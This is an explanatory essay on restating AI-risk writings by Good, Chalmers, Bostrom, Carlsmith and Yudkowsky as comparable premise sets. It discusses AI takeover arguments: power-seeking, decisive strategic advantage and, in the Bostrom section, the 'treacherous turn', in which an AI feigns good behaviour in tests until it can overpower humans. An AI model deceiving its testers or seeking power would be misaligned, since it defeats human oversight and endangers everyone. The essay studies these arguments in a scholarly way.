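# Reconstructing informal writings on AI risk as premise sets that can be compared

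## Why AI risk writings are restated as premises

Several writers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Their arguments appear in a university-press book, blog posts, a foundation's report and a book for the general public, mostly in ordinary prose. Philosophers tend to want a numbered list of claims, called premises, and a conclusion that those claims support. In the spring of 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether a canonical source existed for "the argument for AGI ruin", "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason about roughly the range of things people can. Ruin here means human extinction or something comparably bad.

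Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of AGI ruin for years. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) wrote that the actual reason people expect ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". He said that people have raised their estimated probability of ruin in response to many lines of evidence, and that the evidence that weighed most differs from person to person. He still wrote out five premises. He called this kind of argument "pseudo-deductive" and thought it useful for organising discussion, since people could say which premise they wanted to examine. In a footnote, he added that this was his own attempt, which his colleagues would not necessarily endorse.

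Chalmers had meanwhile been arguing on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and had written his own formulation. Jonathan Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought the two had partly talked past each other. Chalmers kept asking how the considerations fitted together, and Yudkowsky kept pointing him to more considerations. Erhardt's version, posted five days after Bensinger's, has sixteen numbered lines, some of them intermediate conclusions, and relies on the notion of a utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much an agent values them). One request had therefore produced at least three formulations of what everyone involved took to be the same worry.

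A reconstruction is a restatement of a text's reasoning as numbered premises and a conclusion. A premise set consists of the premises that one reconstruction attributes to one text, together with the conclusion they support.

### What a premise set is for

A household example shows the parts.

1. If the boiler has lost pressure, the radiators will stay cold.
2. The boiler has lost pressure.
3. So the radiators will stay cold.

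Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. If a householder has misread the gauge and the boiler has not lost pressure, the argument is still valid but it is not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises. Inferring lost pressure from cold radiators would be invalid, because somebody may have turned the thermostat down.

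Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject at least one of its premises. If the radiators are warm, then line 1 or line 2 is false, and the householder can find out which. Similarly, a critic who thinks an argument for AI catastrophe is valid but disbelieves its conclusion needs to say which premise is wrong.

The comments under Bensinger's post show this working. One reader attacked the first premise, that AI systems that do not value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can. This reader thought indifference was the likelier default, because wanting people dead would also require confidence that the AI could replace all the human activity that keeps it running. Another reader instead disputed the claim that early systems would be capable enough to win, arguing that thinking does not yield new technology without slow physical experiments. These objections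 call for different evidence, but in an argument over whether AI is "dangerous" they would probably have been hard to tell apart. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is deliberately arranged this way, with each argument cut into short steps and selected counterarguments underneath.

Writing out the steps also tests the reasoning, even when no one disagrees. Bensinger had stated several of his premises as "strong defaults", and he needed a further premise to get from these to a conclusion that was "very likely". He granted that a critic could accept every default and still reject that step. In an essay, readers can easily miss such a step. Chalmers had already seen the benefit of writing out premises in his own work. His earlier paper *The Singularity* divided the case for superintelligent machines into an equivalence premise, an extension premise and an amplification premise (roughly,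 that machines will match human intelligence, then exceed it, then exceed it by a great deal), and defended each separately.

Bensinger's point about probability does not make the exercise useless, because a valid argument also carries probabilities from premises to conclusion. Take the doubt about each premise, add the doubts up, and subtract the total from 1. The conclusion is at least that probable:

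P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the premises. Someone 90% sure of each boiler premise should be at least 80% sure that the radiators are cold. With five premises at 90% each, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%. The conclusion may be more probable than this minimum, because the radiators might also be cold for a reason the argument never mentions, such as a failed pump. Bensinger's reply does apply here. If belief in AI ruin rests on many lines of evidence, a single premise set records only one of them, and refuting a premise leaves the others intact.

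Premise sets are most useful here for comparing arguments over time. With the premise sets of an older and a newer text side by side, a reader can look for premises that were kept, dropped or changed. This helps readers judge which criticisms still apply. A rebuttal made years ago still counts if the argument still depends on the claim it rebutted, but critics waste their time attacking a claim that later authors have quietly dropped.

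### The four texts

Four texts, spread over eleven years, supply most of the material for such comparisons. Their authors wrote them for different readers and different ends.

The oldest is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He tried to understand the challenge that machine superintelligence would pose and how best to respond, over fifteen chapters and more than forty pages of endnotes. He warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong and that he had placed each "possibly" and "might" deliberately. He told an interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* that he had no real target audience for the book, except perhaps an earlier version of himself.

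Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He numbered the report's six premises himself and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. His overall estimate of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He said he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments in a way that would help productive debate, rather than to push a particular number.

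Yudkowsky (2022) posted *AGI Ruin* on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum whose regulars had been discussing AI risk for years. It gave 43 numbered reasons for expecting AGI to be lethal, in response to the various reasons people had given him for thinking that humanity would survive it. He described it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". At least one reader also found it poorly organised and wrote *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* to put the points in a new order.

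Yudkowsky wrote his next attempt, with MIRI's president Nate Soares, for everybody else. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Little, Brown on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) hold that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They wanted to rally decision-makers and ordinary people to prevent this. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares put its length at about 60,000 words and said the aim was to bring the conversation into the mainstream. Its plain explanation, parables and one worked-out extinction scenario suit that aim. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI pointed reading groups to discussion questions.

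### Four ideas the arguments use

Bostrom's book and the 2025 book are about superintelligence, which is intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Carlsmith's argument requires less capability. The systems must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research or persuasion, and they must make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

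Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue, but writers apply different standards for it. Carlsmith is concerned with whether a system would seek power in ways nobody intended. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out an enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. So two authors who both write that alignment is hard may be making claims of quite different strength.

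In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine, for example, might care only about counting grains of sand. He allowed for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold complicated motives. The thesis is a claim about what is possible and doesn't by itself establish how likely a real system is to have bad goals.

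Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to want some of the same things along the way, above all survival, resources and power. Bostrom argued that an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom claimed that this holds across a wide range of goals and situations, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such intermediate aims.

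### Where a persistent claim comes from

Qualifiers like "a wide range" and "many" are easy to lose in restatement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university handout, condenses the book's central argument into a few labelled theses. Its instrumental convergence thesis covers "All superintelligent systems, no matter what their final goals", which is much stronger than what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom also argued that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the handout, it has the means to bring any resource on Earth under its control, with no "might". The handout keeps some other hedges, such as calling catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", so this was hardly a careless reading.

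Suppose someone compares the 2014 book with the 2025 one and has written "all superintelligent systems" into the premise set for the newer book. Although the books are the same in either case, the claim will appear unchanged if it is compared with the handout, and strengthened from "many" to "all" if it is compared with Bostrom's own wording.

Readers can mistake an unstated premise for a rejected one. Yudkowsky opens his list by saying that he assumes readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true, and he refers anyone who does not to a different introduction. A reader who collected only the 43 numbered items could wrongly report that he had given up two of Bostrom's main theses.

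Existing opinions do not settle whether the arguments have changed. Carlsmith notes that some writers think they have "shifted" or "drifted" over the years, but it seems to him that the basic thrust has stayed pretty constant. On his account, advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reason to disempower humans. A reader would easily find that broad argument in all four texts. A more specific version that included the speed of AI progress or the number of competing systems might well fit only some of them. So when a reader reports that a claim has survived from 2014 to 2025, it may be unclear whether the claim was in both texts or the reader added it while restating them.

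## From a passage to a numbered argument

Nobody can restate a text as premises without adding something to it. Authors skip steps that seem obvious to them and use one word in two senses, so a reader has to fill in the steps and choose between the senses before numbering the premises. Logic textbooks don't help much. Reinmuth, Siegwart and Tapp, in *Theory and Practice of Logical Reconstruction* (2014), complain that both textbooks and research focus mostly on translating fairly simple sentences into logical notation or closely analysing particular kinds of sentence.

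The philosophers Georg Brun and Gregor Betz give a fuller account in *Analysing practical argumentation* (2016), written for people who work on public policy. In their account, an analyst deletes what does not contribute to the argument, reformulates what is unclear, rearranges the premises and conclusion into a standard form, and adds what is missing. For a text of any length, the work goes roughly like this.

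1. Fix the text boundary, which is the decision about which writings count as part of the text. Notes, online supplements and the author's later replies may be in or out.
2. Find the conclusion and its strength. "Will", "probably will" and "might" make different arguments.
3. Separate the reasons from illustration and rhetoric.
4. Restate each reason as a complete sentence, with the same word for the same thing throughout.
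5. Arrange the steps, showing which reasons support the conclusion directly and which support another reason.
6. Add what is missing. A premise that the argument relies on but the text does not state is an implicit premise.
7. Test validity by looking for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
8. Return to the text, compare, and revise.

The order of the steps is loose. Brun and Betz expect analysts to double back constantly, because each step usually allows several competing restatements and a later choice can upset an earlier one. They also hold that the analyst does more than uncover a structure already in the text. An analyst may aim to understand as accurately as possible what the author argued, or to build the best possible argument along the author's lines. Someone who wants to know whether a claim has persisted needs the first kind of reconstruction,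 and so has to care about faithfulness, the degree to which a reconstruction contains what the author said or was committed to and nothing more.

### Good's paragraph

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", and writers on AI have quoted one paragraph of it ever since. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so he infers that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He says an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

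Many readers have never seen that condition. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers ends the quotation with a full stop after "ever make". The quotation ends at the same point in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web page of extracts from the paper. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity", kept the condition in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*. He also quoted Good's forecast, from elsewhere in the paper, that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

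The choice of text boundary can reverse the direction of the argument. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The quoted paragraph describes what would happen if such a machine existed, and adding the opening sentence makes it part of a case for building one soon. In 1998, in a biographical note for a computing award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", since international competition would keep people from stopping the machines taking over. Treating that note as part of the 1965 paper would date Good's warning of extinction 33 years too early, so the note belongs in a separate premise set with its own date.

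Suppose the passage is the whole paragraph, including the condition. "Thus" introduces the claim about the last invention, which suggests that this claim is the conclusion. Brun and Betz warn that such words are unreliable guides, because a sentence is a premise or a conclusion only by virtue of its role in an argument. Here Good's forecast settles the matter, because he writes there that the machine will be the last invention people need to make "since" it will lead to an intelligence explosion. The explosion is therefore a step toward Good's conclusion. It is also the part that most later writers care about, and reconstructing the argument that far is enough to show the difficulties.

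Little in the passage needs deleting. A longer excerpt would contain more to delete, such as Good's remark that people would fear, respect and perhaps even love these machines, which gives no reason to expect an explosion. But "intelligence explosion" is a metaphor and must be defined literally, as a series of machines, each more intelligent than the one before, that ends far above human intelligence. "Better machines" is also unclear, because Good does not say what they are better at, or better than. A first attempt might read as follows.

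1. The first ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, and surpassing someone at it means being able to design more intelligent machines than they can.
3. So the first ultraintelligent machine could design a more intelligent machine than any human could. (From 1 and 2.)
4. [Humans would design the first ultraintelligent machine.]
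5. So the first ultraintelligent machine could design a machine more intelligent than itself. (From 3 and 4.)
6. [If it could do that, there would be an intelligence explosion.]
7. So if anyone built an ultraintelligent machine, there would be an intelligence explosion. (From 5 and 6.)

The lines in square brackets are additions. Line 4 comes from Chalmers's paraphrase of Good, which adds the condition that humans designed the machine. Line 6 fills a gap in the original, which moves from what a machine could do to what would happen. A machine able to design its successor may not want to, or somebody may switch it off first.

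To test whether line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4, imagine that a thousand engineers build a machine that is far better at design than any one of them but not as good as the thousand working together. Lines 3 and 4 are true, but line 5 may still be false, because the machine may be unable to match what the whole team did in building it. The inference fails because Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", in the singular, although large groups of people design computers.

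The analyst could change "any human" to "any group of humans" throughout, which closes the gap but gives Good a more demanding definition than the one he wrote. Interpretive charity, the policy of preferring readings that make the reasoning better, favours this change. The analyst could instead keep Good's definition and record the gap in the argument. Brun and Betz allow for this, since it is only a hypothesis that an author left something unsaid, and sometimes the argument is just weak.

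No formula settles the choice, but Brun's *Reconstructing Arguments* (2014) proposes to justify such decisions by reflective equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes this method as one in which people start from their initial views on a subject and try to systematise them under a theory or a few principles. Where the views and the principles conflict, people adjust either one until they fit. Brun tries the method on the opening of a dialogue by the medieval philosopher Anselm. Löffler's *A Wide-Reflective-Equilibrium Conception of Reconstructive Formalization* (2014) lists three things that have to fit together: the reader's first impressions of the text's structure and logical quality, the structure and quality of the formal version, and background beliefs about the author and the context.

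Good's wording shows how this works. On a first reading he seems certain, since he wrote "unquestionably". But he also thought the machine only "more probable than not" within the century, so a reader may suspect exaggeration or a contradiction. The numbered version removes the conflict, because "unquestionably" applies to line 7, which is about what would follow if somebody built the machine, while the forecast is about whether anybody will build it. Löffler denies that giving first impressions this much weight simply perpetuates prejudice, but two careful readers may still start from different impressions and settle on different premises.

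### What Chalmers added and dropped

*The Singularity* begins from Good's paragraph and replaces his single kind of machine with three degrees of AI. Plain "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers's simplest version has just two premises, that there will be AI+ and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He then splits the support for the first of these into two steps and adds qualifications, which gives the three premises that he named equivalence, extension and amplification:

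1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters. (Equivalence.)
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will come soon after, absent defeaters. (Extension.)
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after, absent defeaters. (Amplification.)
4. So AI++ will come before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" means within one "before long" plus two "soon after"s. Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

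How much of this is Good's depends on where his text ends.

| Claim | Good's paragraph | Elsewhere in Good's 1965 paper | Chalmers in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build the machine that starts the process | Not claimed | More probable than not, by 2000 | Within centuries, absent defeaters |
| A machine of ordinary human intelligence leads to a more intelligent one | Not claimed | Fairly probable, at double the cost | Within decades, absent defeaters |
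| A machine more intelligent than people leads to an explosion | "Unquestionably" | Claimed again, without "unquestionably" | Within decades, absent defeaters |
| People need make no further inventions | Yes, if the machine is docile enough | Yes, with no condition | Not part of the argument |

Chalmers's equivalence and extension premises both have forerunners in Good's full paper, though not in the paragraph itself. The forerunner of the extension premise is in Good's answer to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence by spending twice as much.

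The three degrees let a reader accept human-level AI and reject everything after it, which Good's single definition does not allow. But Good's machine far surpasses every human from the start, so it may already be AI++ or close to it. In Chalmers's argument, the explosion starts with AI+, which only has to be slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers therefore makes a bolder claim than Good about how little intelligence is enough to start the explosion. Anyone who adds the amplification premise to Good's premise set unintentionally attributes this bolder claim to Good.

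Chalmers's time qualifiers keep the argument from depending on Good's failed forecast, whose deadline had passed ten years before Chalmers wrote. He called his own "within centuries" conservative. That qualifier makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it has no counterpart in Good, whose paragraph gives no dates and whose forecast sets a much shorter deadline. Chalmers's detailed case for amplification leads to AI++ but doesn't show how quickly it comes. To get "soon after", he needs a further premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains.

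The phrase "absent defeaters" supplies the step from "could" to "would" that line 6 had to cover. Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as one, he notes, the conclusion would be close to trivial, because it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Even his narrower definition is blurred at the boundary, since he admits that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might show that the capacity was never there. The phrase also makes his argument weaker than Good's. Chalmers's conclusion could be true even if superintelligence is never built, while Good had no doubt about what an ultraintelligent machine would lead to.

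Chalmers dropped Good's claim about the last invention and, with it, the condition about control. This is reasonable for his purpose, since he first asks whether an explosion will happen and only later in the paper how to steer it towards a good outcome. But it is a serious loss for a history of arguments about AI risk, because Good mentions control nowhere else in the paragraph, and a reader who knew him only through Chalmers's premises would date that worry too late. Barrat, by contrast, reads too much into the condition. He takes it to mean that Good was acutely aware that the machine could turn out disastrously and did not believe people would know how to control it. Good made his claim depend on a docile machine, but he did not estimate how likely docility was, and he left the condition out when he repeated the claim in his forecast.

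### Adding "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true"

Line 6 in the version of Good's argument and the amplification premise in Chalmers's are both conditionals that link the earlier claims to the conclusion. An analyst can make any argument from stated reasons R to a conclusion C valid by adding the premise "if R, then C", because C cannot be false when R and the conditional are both true. CAUL's open textbook page *Implicit premises* applies this to the argument that some people finish school unable to read, so schools should have a more comprehensive literacy programme. The added premise is that if some people finish school unable to read, schools should have such a programme.

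Xie (2020) describes a general policy of this kind, called reconstructive deductivism. Its supporters treat every informal argument as an attempt at a deductively valid one and add an implicit premise wherever the stated premises do not entail the conclusion. They then judge the argument only by the strength of its premises, including any they added.

One objection is that any argument can be made valid this way. For example, this argument is valid: today is Tuesday; if today is Tuesday, AI will cause human extinction by 2040; so AI will cause human extinction by 2040. All the doubt is now about the second premise, and validity no longer distinguishes this argument from a serious one. The reconstruction may also be unfaithful, because an author who offers evidence that makes a conclusion likely has not obviously claimed that the evidence guarantees it. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, an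 open textbook chapter, reports a dispute over whether the conditional is implicit in the author's words or added by the analyst. It also cites Dan Levi, who argued in 1995 that missing premises are a problem only because analysts insist on laying arguments out as premises and conclusions.

Defenders of the method can reply that the doubt already existed and the added premise makes it explicit. Suppose somebody is 80% sure of R and thinks C is 70% likely if R is true. In ordinary logic, the conditional "if R, then C" is false only when R is true and C is false. That has a probability of 80% × 30%, or 24%, so the conditional has a probability of 76%. The doubts about the two premises add up to 44%, so the valid argument guarantees a probability of at least 56% for C, which equals 80% × 70%. Adding the premise therefore leaves the support for C unchanged. *An artificially structured argument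 for expecting AGI ruin* includes a premise of this kind, which links Bensinger's "strong defaults" to his conclusion.

The reply works only if the analyst goes beyond a bare conditional, which gives a critic very little to examine. Brun and Betz call this conditional the "logical minimum" and treat it as a first candidate that a more general premise can often replace. Their example is the economist John Harsanyi's argument against the maximin principle, the rule that people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin favours the dull job. The logical minimum would mention only these two jobs. Brun and Betz prefer to state the maximin principle for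 any two options as the premise, so that a critic can test it against other choices.

Chalmers does the same with amplification. In *The Singularity* he breaks "if there is AI+, there will be AI++" into a chain. AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If superintelligence lies 100δ above the starting point, a hundred such steps are enough to reach it.

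Most of the links hold by definition. The exception is the claim that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have made. Chalmers traces this claim to the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggests ways it could fail. For instance, returns might diminish, with a 10% gain in intelligence leading to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving, they would never add up to more than about 21%. Good skips this assumption with the word "unquestionably", but Chalmers states it, so a critic can look for evidence about diminishing returns.

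The form of the added premise also matters when comparing texts. A bare conditional contains all of a text's other premises in its "if" clause, so two texts that differ anywhere will have different conditionals, and the newer argument will seem to have a new premise. A general premise like the proportionality thesis could be added word for word to reconstructions of a dozen texts, and would then look like a claim that all their authors shared. Brun and Betz put square brackets around their important changes to the original wording, so readers can see which words came from the analyst.

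## The scholarly book and the report with probabilities

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has fifteen chapters, whereas I. J. Good made his argument in one paragraph. Most of the chapters do not argue for any single conclusion, so an analyst who wants to reconstruct the book as a premise set has to choose one. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures*, divided it roughly into three parts, following its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". Bostrom compares routes to superintelligence, asks what a superintelligent agent might want and be able to do, and then considers how people could control one. In the preface he calls it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence will arrive this century, adds that nobody knows for sure, and explains that most of the book is about what would happen afterwards. Readers can disbelieve his chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion and still learn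 from his chapters on control.

### The short argument in chapter 8

In chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom combines three claims from earlier chapters. John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, restated the passage on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in 2014, soon after the book came out. He noted that Bostrom does not set out a formal argument but leaves enough clues to show how one might go. One of the three claims concerns a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. With Bostrom's hedges kept, the argument goes like this.

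1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and so may shape the future of life that began on Earth.
2. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
3. So the first superintelligence could easily have final goals quite unlike human ones. (From 2.)
4. For a wide range of final goals and situations, acquiring more resources would make success more likely.
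5. So the first superintelligence would likely have instrumental reasons to go on acquiring resources without limit. (From 4.)
6. Human beings consist of useful resources, such as atoms, and need many more resources to survive.
7. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that would lead to human extinction. (From 1, 3, 5 and 6.)

The hedges in lines 1, 3 and 5 ("may", "could easily" and "would likely") all come from one sentence on page 116. Lines 2 and 4 are the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Line 7 stays close to Danaher's wording.

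Danaher regards line 7 as essentially the claim that the first superintelligence could pose a significant existential risk. But Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to extinguish "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. A superintelligence built on Earth is itself Earth-originating intelligent life, so human extinction alone does not meet the first half of this definition. To get from line 7 to an existential risk, the analyst has to add the premise that the future the machine made would be drastically worse than the one people could have had. Danaher presumably thought this too obvious to write down, but Carlsmith numbers the step separately and assigns it a probability.

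### Hedges inside the premises

Deleting Bostrom's hedges is the simplest way to deal with them, but it produces an argument he didn't make. Its premises are that the first superintelligence will take control, that it will have inhuman goals, and that it will use up everything people need. This version is easy to test for validity and easy to attack.

Keeping the hedges where they are causes a different problem, because two things can each be possible without being possible together, like heads and tails on a single coin toss. Suppose that only a very careful project could get far enough ahead of its rivals for its machine to gain a decisive advantage, and that the same care would give the machine humane goals. If nobody knows whether a careful or a careless project will finish first, then the first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage, and it could easily have inhuman goals. But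 it can't have both in this example, so lines 1 and 3 are true and line 7 is false.

An analyst can close the gap by applying one hedge to all three claims together: there is a real possibility that the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, has inhuman goals and has reasons to take everything. This is stronger than saying that each is possible separately, and it is probably what Bostrom meant, since he made all three points about the same machine in the same sentence.

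Readers still can't tell from that how large the possibility is. Suppose one reader takes "may" to mean 30%, "could easily" 50% and "would likely" 80%, each conditional on the earlier claims being true. Multiplying the three gives 12%. Another reader, who takes the same words to mean 5%, 20% and 60%, gets 0.6%. Their results differ by a factor of twenty, though neither has obviously misread the English.

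Line 3 is also hedged less than line 2. The orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible "in principle". As Carlsmith notes, crediting Chalmers, high intelligence could still go with some goals much more often than others in practice, so "could easily" does not follow. Line 3 needs another premise, perhaps that nothing in the way people build the first superintelligence will make humane goals likely. A critic who thinks developers will manage to give it such goals should dispute that premise and can accept the orthogonality thesis.

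Lines 4 and 5 also involve a less obvious choice: whether to separate two claims that Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence joins with the word "implying". The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve many different goals in many situations. The second is that many agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

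Danaher's version has the superintelligence "likely to converge" on useful sub-goals, which sounds like a claim about what it will pursue. In the sentence on page 116, Bostrom claims only that it would likely have reasons. Line 5 includes only the claim about reasons, so the most that follows in line 7 is that the machine could have a reason to cause extinction. To conclude anything about what the machine would probably do, the argument also needs the claim about pursuit. Thorstad adds that even the claim about pursuit is not enough, because many people pursue money but very few seek permanent control over humanity. The missing premise would have to cover how much power the machine would pursue and how much it would harm everyone else to get it.

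Hedges like Bostrom's are therefore part of a premise set, and an analyst who simplifies or drops them can change what follows from it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduce the case for AI risk to two premises, which leaves even fewer places to record such hedges.

### From one passage to the whole book

Bostrom starts adding premises on the next page, where he considers the objection that developers would test a new AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. He replies that behaving well during testing is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. A sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would therefore cooperate until it was too strong for human opposition to matter. He calls this change of behaviour the treacherous turn.

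Danaher thinks the testing objection counts against the conclusion of the short argument but not against any of its premises. This is impossible if the argument is valid. The objection may not count against the conclusion either, because the conclusion is only that extinction could happen. Otherwise, the argument must rely on an unstated premise about testing, which Bostrom supports with the treacherous turn.

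The analyst then has to decide whether the premise is that good behaviour in tests may not show that an AI is safe, or the stronger claim that no amount of good behaviour could. Danaher worries that Bostrom's reasoning leads to the stronger claim, in which case people might already have built a dangerous AI that is hiding its intentions. He expects that Bostrom would lower his estimate of the danger after enough reassuring evidence, but he finds no such qualification in the chapter and isn't sure what Bostrom accepts. The weaker premise is enough to answer the objection, which relies on tests being dependable. It is also safer to attribute to Bostrom, who chose his hedges deliberately.

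Including the whole book also changes the conclusion. Gregor Betz, Brun's co-author on practical argumentation, wrote the handout *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which maps the argument chapter by chapter. Betz takes from chapters 2 to 5 the claim that the creation of a superintelligent system within this century is "a serious possibility", because several technological routes lead there and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves. The short passage in chapter 8 does not depend on this claim, because it is about what the first superintelligence would be like if there were one. A critic who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could object on that ground to Betz's version, but not to lines 1 to 7.

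In Betz's map, the danger becomes a premise in a further argument. People could try to control a superintelligence by limiting what it can do or by choosing its motives. Limits are unreliable, because a superintelligence would probably find ways of acting on the world that people had missed. Choosing its motives is therefore the only approach that could prevent a takeover, so people need to develop methods for designing its values. Someone could accept that the danger is real but reject this conclusion about what people should do, perhaps because they trust the limits more than Bostrom does.

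The policy chapters contain arguments that support conflicting policies. One reason to slow down the development of superintelligence is that it is dangerous. But Betz also sets out an argument, from pages 293 and 294 of his copy, that starts from the same danger and concludes that a serious research effort should start early. Reducing the risk takes a period of serious preparation, which will begin only when large parts of society take the prospect seriously, and they will do so only after a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier also takes longer to finish, because the technology it builds on is less advanced. Starting early therefore leaves more time to prepare.

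Betz lists this argument among the pros and cons that decision-makers might weigh. Its appearance in Bostrom's book is not enough reason to put its conclusion in his premise set, since people who survey a subject write out arguments they are only considering. For comparisons with later texts, one workable premise set is lines 1 to 7 plus the premise about testing, with the claim about this century listed separately. The testing premise matters because a reader who stopped at page 116 would mistakenly think that later texts introduced the worry about AIs deceiving their testers.

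### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith did the selecting himself by examining only one version of the worry. The table lists his six premises, the earlier premises each one assumes, and his credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in each. "APS" is his abbreviation for the advanced, planning and strategically aware systems his argument is about.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Assumes | Credence (2021) | Product so far |
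|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, causing (say) over $1 trillion of damage between them | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
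| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. He treats it as a lower bound, because a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He says he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result varied from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

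An appendix has a shorter list of three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.55%, which he also rounds to about 5%. This is lower than the product for the longer list, but it should be at least as high, because the shorter list omits the premise about incentives and so covers every scenario on the longer list and some others. The discrepancy of about half a percentage point hardly matters beside a range of 1% to 40%, but it is a reason not to treat the decimal places in the table as his considered opinion.

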